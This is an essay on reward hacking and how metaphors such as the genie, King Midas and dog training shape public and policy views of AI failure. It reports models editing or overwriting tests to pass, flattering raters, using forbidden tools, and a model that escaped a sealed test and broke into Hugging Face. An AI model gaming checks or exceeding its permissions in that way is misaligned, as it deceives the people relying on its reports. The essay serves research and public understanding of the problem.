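# Metaphors for reward hacking and how they shape public and political views of AI failure

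## What reward hacking is and what a metaphor can hide

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the measure people use to train or judge an AI system, without doing what they meant the measure to capture. A coding assistant told to fix a bug may instead rewrite the test that detects it. A chatbot may start flattering users because the people who rate its answers like agreement. Researchers used to see such cases mainly in video games and simulated robots. Now that language models write software and run commands on real computers, the same failure occurs in the training of commercial models.

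Most people outside the field hear about reward hacking through stories about a genie who grants wishes to the letter, King Midas, a student who cheats on a test, or an agent gone rogue. Each story conveys part of the mechanism and omits the rest, and readers need a fairly exact understanding of the mechanism to tell which parts are missing.

### Training by reward

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further on tasks, and much of this later training uses scores. The model writes several answers to the same task, and a grader, which can be a program, another AI model or a person, gives each answer a number. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simple version called rejection sampling, in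 which developers generate answers, rank them with a scoring model and retrain on the best.

What people want from a model is usually hard to specify and check, so developers reward a proxy, something easier to measure that tends to go along with it. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort graders by where the score comes from and find a weakness in each kind. A "reward model" learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer, so the system being trained can gain by sounding authoritative or formatting its answers tidily. An AI judge has its own blind spots. A test program seems more reliable because a sum is either right or wrong, but it often checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess with invented working gets the same mark as a proof.

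A near-synonym, specification gaming, emphasises how the goal is worded. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, an essay from the AI laboratory DeepMind, use it for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the outcome its designer intended. In one of their examples, designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's underside, measured while the arm was not touching it. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues put the fault in the description of the task, since the learning algorithm had worked properly. They see the same inventiveness in Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which startled human experts. A weaker algorithm might never have found the flip, so getting the objective right matters more as algorithms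 improve.

Most writers use the two terms interchangeably, which does little harm except when someone quotes a rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in AI evaluation, finds several distinct mechanisms under one name: exploiting a learned reward model, exploiting visible test cases, manipulating the test environment, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It advises against pooling them into a single rate. On one benchmark it cites, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a related model with additional reward-based training, did so in 13.9%. The difference suggests that the additional training matters, but it comes from one family of models on one set of tasks.

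### Goodhart's law and a formal definition

Economists already knew the problem in 1975, when Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look selective and climb in the ratings.

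Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant. "Regressional" Goodhart needs only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. A basketball team that picks players on height alone, for example, will get some who play badly. "Extremal" Goodhart occurs when hard optimisation pushes a system out of the range where the correlation held. This is harder to foresee, because the measure seemed to work under weaker optimisation. "Causal" Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure but the goal doesn't improve, because the measure never caused the goal. "Adversarial" Goodhart requires another party with an interest in exploiting the measure.

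How much harm comes from optimizing a measure depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak, and raising the measure mostly keeps helping. If they have a thick tail, thicker than the goal's, a few cases are wildly overrated, and among the very top scores a higher measure goes with a worse outcome. A test suite that an agent can overwrite looks like a source of thick-tailed errors, because the agent can get full marks for work that has no value.

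Skalse and colleagues turned the intuition into a definition. Call a system's whole pattern of behaviour a policy, written π, and let J stand for the score that a policy earns on average. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change of behaviour raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, all of equal worth to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy is not hackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy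 while being worth less to the owner.

But the proxy may no longer be safe if the robot can act partly at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine days in ten. The proxy gives the first robot the higher score, 1 to 0.9, but the second is better for the owner, 1.9 to 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all possible policies, including random ones, a proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy the same way the true reward does, or if it gives every policy the same score and so provides nothing to learn from. Some useful safe proxies do exist when the system can choose only from a finite set of policies.

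This is a strict standard, as they acknowledge. A proxy fails it if any harmful improvement exists, whether or not training would ever find it. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a rival definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which requires the proxy to track the true reward under some baseline behaviour, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking then means doing worse than the baseline on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the less strict of the two. Both definitions compare scores with outcomes, regardless of what the system knows or intends.

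### A worked example

In a simplified example, a coding model can either try to solve a task, which passes the tests 30% of the time, or game the tests, say by overwriting them, which passes every time. At the start, it games the tests in 1% of attempts. Each training round multiplies each strategy's share of attempts by its pass rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%.

In the first round, the honest part shrinks from 99 to 29.7 and the gaming part stays at 1, for a total of 30.7. Gaming's share of the total therefore more than triples, from 1% to 3.3%.

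| After round | Share of gaming | Tests passed | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30.7% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 37.1% | 27.0% |
| 3 | 27.2% | 49.1% | 21.8% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 13.4% |
| 8 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 0.2% |

Over eight rounds, a model almost entirely stops doing the work while its pass rate rises steadily from 31% to over 99%. Anyone who watches only the pass rate would think the model was improving.

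The odds of gaming against solving grow by a factor of 1/0.3, or 3.33, in every round. Gaming that starts at 0.1% instead of 1% passes the halfway mark only two rounds later, in the sixth round instead of the fourth. The honest pass rate matters much more. If the model could really solve 90% of its tasks instead of 30%, gaming would need about 44 rounds to reach half. So a loophole spreads fastest where the tasks are hard. A hack that the model never tries stays at a share of zero. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training favours, argues that many current language models probably finish training without certain hacks that would have earned reward, because they never found them.

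This selection rule is simplified, but it is close to the method in *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023). The researchers sampled answers from Google's PaLM 2 models, kept the ones that passed an automatic check, retrained on those and repeated the process. In their mathematics too, each answer's new weight is its old probability times its reward. But their gains faded after a couple of rounds, and no real model has exactly two strategies.

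Common reinforcement learning methods also use the answers that fail. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) trained one small model on counting problems in two ways. Retraining it on passing answers barely changed its accuracy, which reached 66.9%. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that judges each answer against the average of its group, reached 77.8% on the same problems. Before any of this training, the model could already solve 98% of a hundred test problems at least once in 64 attempts, and GRPO made those occasional successes regular. If a grader rewards gaming as it does success, the same training should make occasional gaming regular too.

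Something very like the example has happened with real models. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle, to combine given numbers to reach a target, and two files they could edit, one containing the puzzle and the other the test. Passing the test was the proxy. A separate check, never used in training, showed whether the sum was right. The researchers collected 16,000 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed, including about 1.2% that had cheated. They trained smaller models on this collection and then by reward. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up hacking 96.3% of the time, practically always by making the test return "true" whatever the answer.

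Those figures make the 1% and 99% in the invented case seem less far-fetched. But Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same training, and only two of eight models learned to hack when they were trained by reward without first being trained on the contaminated examples.

The selection rule doesn't require a wish, greed or intent. The gaming share grows only because the grader passes it more often. This is why Ringer, in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, objects to the usual comparison with a dog that learns to sit for a biscuit. The model never receives anything. The score goes to the algorithm, which then changes the model. Ringer instead imagines asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding those that do and killing the others. In time this produces dogs that sit on command, though none of them ever ate a biscuit. Turner had argued in 2022, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward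 shapes a system's habits and should not be mistaken for the system's goal.

Some models may still pursue their scores. *The behavioral selection model* lists reward-seeking among the motives that selection could favour, and a patchwork of narrow habits is another candidate. Both would produce the same high scores in training, so the scores alone are poor evidence of a motive, and a story that gives the model one goes beyond that evidence.

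### What a metaphor carries over

The biscuit and the breeder are metaphors for the same process. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson developed the standard account of how metaphors work, and *Metaphors for AI*, Making Science Public's overview of recent research, finds that scholars who study talk about AI use it widely. In this account, a metaphor applies the structure of a familiar source to a target. People attack positions and defend claims, for example, because they treat argument as war. The mapping is the list of which parts of the source stand for which parts of the target.

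A metaphor can be checked by listing what each part stands for. In the biscuit story, food stands for the score and a hungry dog for the model, so hacking a test becomes tricking the owner. In the breeding story, the breeder's decision about which dogs have puppies stands for the score, so a hacked test means that the breeder selected for the wrong trait. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* recommends the comparison because developers choose the text a model learns from and design the rewards, much as breeders control the conditions their animals live in. But the breeding story also leaves something out, since dogs know nothing about how dog shows are judged, while large models, as Wang and colleagues stress, can reason about their own evaluation.

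A mapping becomes a framing when it makes one cause, one culprit and one remedy stand out. In the Countdown experiment, it is true to say that "the model cheated on its test" and also that "the researchers let the model edit its own test". People who hear only the first description will want to correct the model, while people who hear only the second will want to lock the file. Making Science Public gives the familiar example of "hallucination", a word for a chatbot's false statements that shifts responsibility from the developers to the model. The same overview found no academic study of the metaphors in AI safety, such as "guardrails" and "alignment". Anyone who wants to know how stories about reward hacking affect people therefore has to rely on research on other subjects.

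### Where metaphors act on policy

Matthijs Maas has done the most to trace how such choices affect government. His literature review *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) collects 55 analogies for AI and argues that metaphors act at five stages.

Metaphors influence innovation before any regulator gets involved. Talk of the electric car as a "computer on wheels" reportedly helped to keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1. Metaphors also influence who studies a technology's impacts and with what tools, as when the similarity between software code and legal text drew legal scholars to study code. They help to set the policy agenda. Campaigns against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines benefited from a focus on horrible injuries, while the phrase "killer robots" has worked less well. Metaphors then frame how policy is made, and early debates about nanotechnology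 drew on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified crops. Finally, they affect legislation and the courts, where lawyers routinely reason by analogy. Artists who sued the makers of AI image generators called the programs collage tools, which suggests copying, while defenders compared them to an art inspector who takes measurements, which suggests fair use.

Maas lists reward hacking under two frames, AI as an "evolutionary process" and AI as an "optimization process". He says the optimisation frame discourages people from relying on human-like intuitions about how a system will behave. Most headlines use neither frame. Regulators may well use a different one, and *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, The Regulatory Review's summary of Maas's argument, identifies "product" as a likely choice. Product law deals well with defects that injure a customer, but Maas worries that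 it overlooks risks during development, which is when a model learns to game its tests.

Maas does not treat the influence of metaphors as absolute. He cites an experiment on crime in which changing the metaphor shifted opinion but did not reverse the majority view. His historical cases are suggestive rather than conclusive. The US military spoke of "cyberspace" as a domain of conflict, like land or sea, and the government created US Cyber Command, but the military also had networks to defend and budgets to win. A literature review can show that the word and the institution were associated, but not whether the government would have created the command without the word.

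### Six questions and three levels of influence

Maas recommends asking which features a metaphor highlights, which it hides, what could be said instead, and what each choice implies for regulation. These questions can be more specific for reward hacking because its relevant features are known.

1. **Goal gap.** Does the story show a difference between what people wanted and what they asked for or measured?
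2. **Training pressure.** Does it show repeated scoring that makes a behaviour more common? A story with a single wish or a single decision has no place for the eight rounds in the table above.
3. **Flawed grader.** Is there a test, a judge or a scoring model in the story that somebody could repair?
4. **Knowledge and hiding.** Does the story imply that the system knows its behaviour is unwanted, and conceals it? The selection rule needs neither. Some real models may show both, so this calls for evidence case by case.
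5. **Spread to other behaviour.** Does the story allow for hacking in one task to change conduct elsewhere? Khalifa and colleagues found that models which had learned to hack their number puzzle carried the habit over to ordinary programming problems.
6. **Human responsibility.** Are the people who chose the measure, built the grader and released the system anywhere in the picture?

A metaphor can fail several of these and still be useful if the speaker needs it to make only one point. It misleads people when they draw conclusions from a part of the story that has no counterpart in the machine.

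A metaphor's influence on politics can be divided into three levels. *Mention* means that somebody has used the metaphor, such as a senator at a hearing, a minister in a speech, or a journalist. *Argument* means that somebody has derived a proposal from it, such as "AI is like this, so the law should do that". *Effect* means that a decision demonstrably changed because of the metaphor, for example that a clause entered a bill or a vote moved. A transcript is enough to establish a mention. An argument takes closer reading, because speakers often set a vivid comparison beside a proposal that does not depend on it. The test is whether the proposal still follows when the comparison is removed.

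A metaphor's effects are much harder to show. Suppose a committee hears in spring that AI models are like students who cheat, and in summer adopts a bill that requires outside examiners for AI models. The metaphor may have influenced the bill, but at least three other explanations fit the order of events equally well. The incident that led to the hearing may have persuaded the members by itself, in which case a dry technical account of it would have produced the same bill. A company, a campaign group or a firm that sells testing may have lobbied for the bill and supplied its text, using the metaphor only to present it. Or reports and drafts may have asked for outside testing before the metaphor was used, in which case the idea did not come from the comparison with students, although the comparison may have helped it pass.

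Dated drafts can usually settle the question of age. The incident and the lobbying are harder to rule out. For those, one would want a legislator's or staff member's own account of why the text changed, ideally written at the time, or two similar incidents that reached lawmakers under different metaphors and led to different proposals.

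## The genie that grants the wish as worded

Someone makes a wish, a magical servant grants it exactly as worded, and the wisher regrets it. The plot is much older than computers, and its servants include genies, a monkey's paw, an enchanted broom and a clay golem. People began applying it to learning machines when those machines could barely win at checkers. In 2026, two writers on computer security proposed a test for commercial AI agents based on it.

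### Wiener's literal-minded magic

Norbert Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Many such tales, he wrote, assume that magic is literal-minded. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and is offered that sum as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier.

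People still quote Wiener's conclusion that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". They less often quote his condition, that the machine acts too fast for anyone to interfere once it has started. The sorcerer's apprentice gave a careless order, but he nearly drowned because he could not stop the broom. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener explained that people usually get what they want through feedback, by comparing the results so far with what they hoped for and turning back if they must. They cannot do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car without a handle for taking over.

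Wiener also understood how training could produce this kind of failure. He described a checkers program at IBM that adjusted the weight it gave to pieces and mobility according to which past games it had won, and that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours. Then he imagined the same method applied to nuclear war. A machine would have to learn from war games because there wouldn't be enough real wars to learn from. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while the country was destroyed. Wiener was describing reward hacking without using the term, since the machine learns to raise a proxy score while the real outcome gets worse. This account doesn't come from the fairy tales, where the enchanted broom follows its orders without learning from practice.

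### A wish machine without a mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since around 2000, retold the story in a 2007 essay, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". His genie is a device called the Outcome Pump, which repeatedly resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask for her to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. You could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries, and each further condition still leaves out something you care about. Yudkowsky concluded that a wish is safe only with a genie that shares your whole standard of judgement, and that you would hardly need to tell such a genie your wish.

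The Outcome Pump resembles machine learning more closely than any of the older tales do. It discards futures until one passes a test, much as rejection sampling discards answers until one passes the grader, and it never interprets the wish. The explosion satisfies the test, so it can occur without the device intending it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "genie" a technical sense in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His genie is a system that carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next, unlike an "oracle", which only answers questions. He discussed the wish problem mainly as "perverse instantiation". For example, a system with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into grins. A later post on LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essay, describes how much of this Wiener had anticipated (*Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*).

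### The Genie coefficient

In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan propose measuring the problem in products that people already use. They say the change has come from the harness, the ordinary code around a model that gives it a browser, a command line or a bank account and decides how long it may run without asking. The programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar. It found the bug after opening browsers, writing its own screenshot tool, rebuilding the faulty page and setting up a web server to take measurements.

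The name "genie coefficient" is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. Schneier and Raghavan give no formula, and their definition changes from essay to essay. In *IEEE Spectrum*, they define it as the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did. Taken strictly, that would give a perfect score to a genie that grants every wish exactly as worded. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), written for *The Guardian*, defines it as the gap between people's words and their meaning, but that gap is a fact about language, so it would be the same for every AI. *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), written for the law and policy site Lawfare, has a workable definition, which is how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant.

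One version of the metaphor has two kinds of genie. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, takes the request literally and returns something the user never intended. Asked to deal with spam calls, it changes the user's phone number. A "golem" genie delivers what the user wanted but damages whatever is in the way. Asked for a concert ticket, it rents servers to pose as millions of buyers, so the user gets in and everybody else waits longer. A single task can fail in both ways. Neither category includes plain mistakes, such as fetching the second quarter's figures instead of the third's, or attacks in which an outsider tricks the AI with planted instructions.

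Under a test taken from law, an agent passes if it acted on the request as a reasonable person would have understood it. Schneier and Raghavan argue that more careful wording can't replace this judgement. They illustrate the point with a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. A friend fetching coffee knows without being told not to take a stranger's cup. Deciding what is reasonable therefore takes human judges, and coding, law and medicine each need their own test because their customs differ.

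The proposed test would tempt the agent with tasks that each contain a shortcut or a misreading that fits the wording but that a reasonable person would reject. Some tasks have no honest solution. The agent works with real tools in an isolated copy of a real system. Testers run the same model in several harnesses to learn which limits hold it back and should be required. They score the two kinds of genie separately and together, and weight each failure by the harm it would do. They also check that the job gets done, since a model could otherwise earn full marks by refusing everything or asking endless questions.

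They also want the score to reflect an agent's worst behaviour. This makes sense for agents, because an average would hide the one booking in a hundred that involved breaking into an airline's database. But it makes the result depend on how many tasks the testers run. If an agent breaks in on 1% of tasks, a trial of ten tasks will catch it about 10% of the time, and a trial of a hundred tasks about 63% of the time. Two laboratories could test the same agent and publish opposite findings, so the benchmark would have to fix the number of attempts.

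The most consequential part of the proposal is its rule about blame. Criminal courts consider what a person meant to do as well as what they did, and Schneier and Raghavan would similarly hold users accountable for the plain intent of their requests. If an AI system violates the reasonable meaning of an instruction, they would attribute the misbehaviour to the system rather than the user.

### Who answers for the wish

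Chris Heinz objected to the essay in a comment on Schneier's blog, writing "No, no, no!" He argued that everyone knows agents are unreliable, so whoever chooses to use one is responsible for the result. Likewise, he wrote, a company that builds a bridge from steel with a 10–15% collapse rate can't excuse a collapse by saying it never intended one.

The bridge comparison suits a firm that lets an agent act freely in its customers' accounts. It fits less well when someone uses an agent to book a holiday, because that person has no way to test the model. In that case, the company that trained and sold the model is in the builder's position. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes US senator Josh Hawley applying much the same principle to developers: "if you break it, you pay for it."

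Another commenter on the *Guardian* essay, signing as Lambda, raised a harder case. Suppose a million people each give an agent an instruction that has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a break-in. We would expect one break-in, yet no user had a guilty mind, and the user whose agent broke in may have no money to pay for the damage. Lambda wondered about compulsory insurance. The blame rule protects that user, but blaming "the AI's misbehaviour" doesn't identify anyone who could pay the victim, so the rule is incomplete unless it also holds a developer or an operator responsible.

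Another objection is that the genie metaphor draws attention to the wish when the trouble lies in the powers people hand over. *The Genie Problem* (2026), a reply in the newsletter EHO Musings, asks why anyone let Fable open browsers and build tools to fix a scroll bar. The writer would have told the agent to find the root cause first and propose the smallest reasonable fix, and would then have approved a three-line change. On this view, a useful benchmark would count how often an agent takes on more authority without asking. The essay accuses Schneier and Raghavan of relying on clear instructions and well-aligned models while neglecting observation and hard limits. That is a little unfair, since they would vary the harness to find out which limits work. Still, people can restrict permissions now, without waiting for someone to build the benchmark.

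Networking Nerd's *AI Isn't a Genie, It's an Intern* rejects the genie metaphor. It argues that the genie of Dungeons & Dragons knows what you meant and looks for a loophole, so people who picture one respond with rules and restrictions, whereas an AI system lacks context. An intern who lacked context would ask questions, and the piece says developers should build systems that do the same and treat the questions as a feature. This is sensible advice for an office, but as an account of reward hacking it omits scoring. If a grader rewards only finished tasks, an agent that stops to ask earns nothing, and training will make it ask less often, however willing it was to ask at the start.

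Some readers worried more about the benchmark than the metaphor. A commenter called Bcs found it ironic to cure the aggressive pursuit of a goal by giving AI companies another goal to pursue aggressively, but allowed that a few carefully chosen targets might be safer than millions of careless ones. Clive Robinson, a regular on the blog, compared a deliberately tempting test to leaving a curious toddler alone with a loaded gun in a safe. There was a recent precedent for his concern. In July 2026, an OpenAI model that had escaped from a supposedly sealed test broke into the company Hugging Face.

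### The six questions put to the genie

The genie metaphor is most useful for explaining the **goal gap**. Anyone who knows the story understands at once that a servant can fulfill a request but miss its purpose, and that a cleverer servant makes this problem worse.

The genie metaphor conveys **training pressure** badly because a wish happens only once. The Outcome Pump, which discards futures, is the exception, but few people outside the field have heard of it. The tale also has no **flawed grader**, since nobody marks the genie's work, and listeners learn only to word the wish better. Schneier and Raghavan give the example of a coding agent that is told to make software pass its tests and does so by editing the tests. The genie's moral is to add "without editing the tests" to the instruction. A developer who understood the mechanism would also check whether the model had received full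 marks for edited tests during training, and would lock the test file.

It is easy to confuse two gaps here. Reward hacking arises from the gap between a developer's goal and the score used in training. The other gap is between what a user means and what the user says. The Genie coefficient measures this second gap, because it is applied to agents at work, long after training. A model that learned to game its tests may do the same when a user's request is perfectly clear, and rewording the request will then help less than the genie story suggests.

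The metaphor is weakest on knowledge and hiding. The usual genie goes wrong because it takes words at face value. Current models often understand the request quite well and take the shortcut anyway, sometimes after writing that the user would not want it. Schneier and Raghavan themselves mention agents that, under pressure, used tools they had been told not to use, so the failure did not come from an unstated instruction.

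Writers on AI risk had an answer to this before such models existed. Critics used to object that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also understand what its makers meant. Bostrom replied that it might understand this and still act on the goal it had been given, and Rob Bensinger put the reply into the title of a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". A system can understand an intention without being guided by it, so developers have to build in that guidance separately. The reply fits trained language models fairly well. They learn in detail what people mean from the text they read, and later training rewards them for passing tests, whether or not they use that knowledge. However, "doesn't care" suggests a settled attitude, and a high score is poor evidence of one. The reply also changes the metaphor, because a servant that understands and goes ahead regardless is more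 like a dishonest employee than an enchanted broom.

The story doesn't show a failure spreading to other behaviour. Each wish goes wrong separately, and the broom that floods the house doesn't go on to misbehave in other ways.

The tales place **human responsibility** mostly on the wisher, whom they judge severely, and seldom mention whoever made the lamp. Wiener was more exact about responsibility than the stories he used. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he described "gadget worshipers", people who admire machines partly because a machine lets them shift responsibility for a dangerous decision, and he compared them to a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks. On that reading, the people to watch are those who find it convenient to have a genie to blame.

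### The genie that won't go back in the bottle

"Genie" has a second meaning in politics that has little to do with wishes. A genie out of the bottle is a technology that nobody can take back. Wiener used this meaning too, advising in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that a djinnee found in a bottle had better be left there. The tale behind it is "The Fisherman and the Jinni" from the *Arabian Nights*, which he later listed among his stories of literal-minded magic. It doesn't really belong there, because the jinni grants no wish in his retelling. It has sworn to kill whoever frees it. Unlike the genie in the political metaphor, the original goes back into its jar, because the fisherman flatters it into showing how it fitted inside and then closes the lid.

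Senator Cory Booker used the modern version at a U.S. Senate hearing on AI oversight on 16 May 2023. "There's no way to put this genie in the bottle," he told Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, according to the transcript in *Senate Hearing 118-037* (2023). When Booker asked for advice on forming an agency, Marcus answered that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles", such as self-improving machines, which people might never want to build. He recommended early international meetings with experts on how agencies grow, and new scientific tools for detecting misinformation and cybercrime.

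Booker had already argued for an agency by comparing AI with the car, which several federal bodies regulate, so his proposal didn't depend on the genie. The image added only the premise that nobody could stop the technology. Marcus then used the same image to make the opposite point, that a bottle that is still sealed can stay sealed. The exchange shows that the metaphor was mentioned and, at most, that it formed part of an argument against trying to halt AI altogether.

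Wiener's Chicago lecture is an early example of the wish-granting genie in a public speech, and the Lawfare essay of 2 September 2026 brought the metaphor to readers who work on policy. Wiener wanted people to state their purposes carefully and to remain able to intervene before the machine finished. Schneier and Raghavan want a measurement. They also remind readers that laws, unions, standards, courts and public opinion eventually shaped earlier technologies that salesmen had called inevitable, and they insist that people need no technical training to have a say. These proposals all assume that the genie can be corrected. Talk of a genie out of its bottle leads instead to decisions about whether to build a system, who may have it, and which agency or treaty should govern those already released.

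A developer who finds that a model games its tests can repair the grader and train again. But someone who hears "genie" and thinks of one let out of its bottle will conclude that it is too late to fix the problem, which is true only of copies that have left the developer's control. Because "genie" can mean either the one that grants wishes too literally or the one that can't be put back, counting how often legislators use the word would reveal very little about how many of them have reward hacking in mind.

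### OpenAI's answer to the wish

One reader of the Lawfare essay, signing as A Nonny Bunny, suggested solving the wish problem by telling the AI not to do things that no reasonable person would want. OpenAI has tried something similar at greater length in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), writing that models taking more consequential actions must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and use judgement when the instructions don't cover a situation.

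OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection of the Spec explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what somebody wants. Under this policy, a model should act like the friend who fetches the coffee. The tales usually have a single wisher, but the Spec also covers conflicts among several parties. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. An updated "chain of command" determines how to settle conflicts among the three.

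Faithfulness addresses the Dionysus genie, which misses what the user meant. It helps less with the golem, because many people would be happy to get a concert ticket and wouldn't ask about the queue. For that case the Spec relies on its values of harm minimisation, which covers the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care, which extends to the people those actions affect.

The Spec probably didn't get the idea from the genie essays. OpenAI had already discussed underspecified instructions, and the letter and spirit of what users ask, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, four months before the Genie coefficient appeared. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October text with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have answers too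 obvious to teach a model or a reader how to handle hard cases, which are what a genie benchmark would consist of.

OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the revised Model Spec and says it is exploring new training methods, according to a Reuters story carried by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026). Those methods face a problem that the wish stories leave out. Using rewards to train a model to be faithful requires scoring faithfulness, and the score is a proxy whether a person or another model assigns it. An agent that quietly edits a test and reports that it understood exactly what the user wanted may get the same score as one that did the work.

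## King Midas and the wrongly stated objective

King Midas of Phrygia took in Silenus, an old companion of the god Dionysus, who offered Midas a wish in return. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. He was delighted until dinner, when the bread hardened in his hand and the wine turned to gold in his mouth. In the best-known ancient version, Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, he admits his mistake and begs for help. The god sends him to wash in the river Pactolus, which carries the power away.

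People who use the story to explain AI usually leave out the river where Midas washes away his golden touch. In a review on the website AI and Faith, the king dies "in misery and starvation". This ending isn't a modern invention, since Aristotle also mentions a Midas who starves, but it omits the part where Midas notices his mistake and someone else can reverse it. *What Midas Forgot* (Larson, 2026) includes the death of the king's daughter, but Nathaniel Hawthorne, who added her to the story in the nineteenth century, also brought her back to life. The missing ending matters because much of the research that Midas now illustrates is about keeping mistakes reversible.

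### How Midas came to stand for a bad objective

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, did more than anyone to make Midas the usual example. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short piece for Edge.org, he still listed the king with the genie and the sorcerer's apprentice, as versions of one old story in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." He also explained the problem mathematically. When a system optimises something that involves *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

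Pursuing an objective can destroy things that the objective doesn't mention. If Midas's objective counts only gold, then every loaf, chair or relative that turns to gold raises the total, and the highest-scoring palace is solid gold. The bread is lost because it can be turned into gold.

By 2016 Midas had become the main metaphor. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, quotes Russell describing a robot that pursues its objective "brilliantly to the destruction of mankind" because the objective is wrong. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell argues that this fault runs through his whole field, which relies on a "standard model" in which people supply an objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. The model works for chess, where checkmate fully states what the player wants, but works badly for medical treatment, where patients, relatives, hospitals and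 taxpayers want different things and nobody can list them all in advance. Economists and control engineers build on the same model, so Russell's criticism applies to their fields too.

People explaining ordinary products also took up the Midas comparison. The podcast 80,000 Hours used it to introduce Russell's view of YouTube's recommendation system, which optimised for viewing time. Larson uses it to introduce reinforcement learning, because someone has to decide what counts as reward before an agent can maximise it.

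### A machine that asks "Are you sure?"

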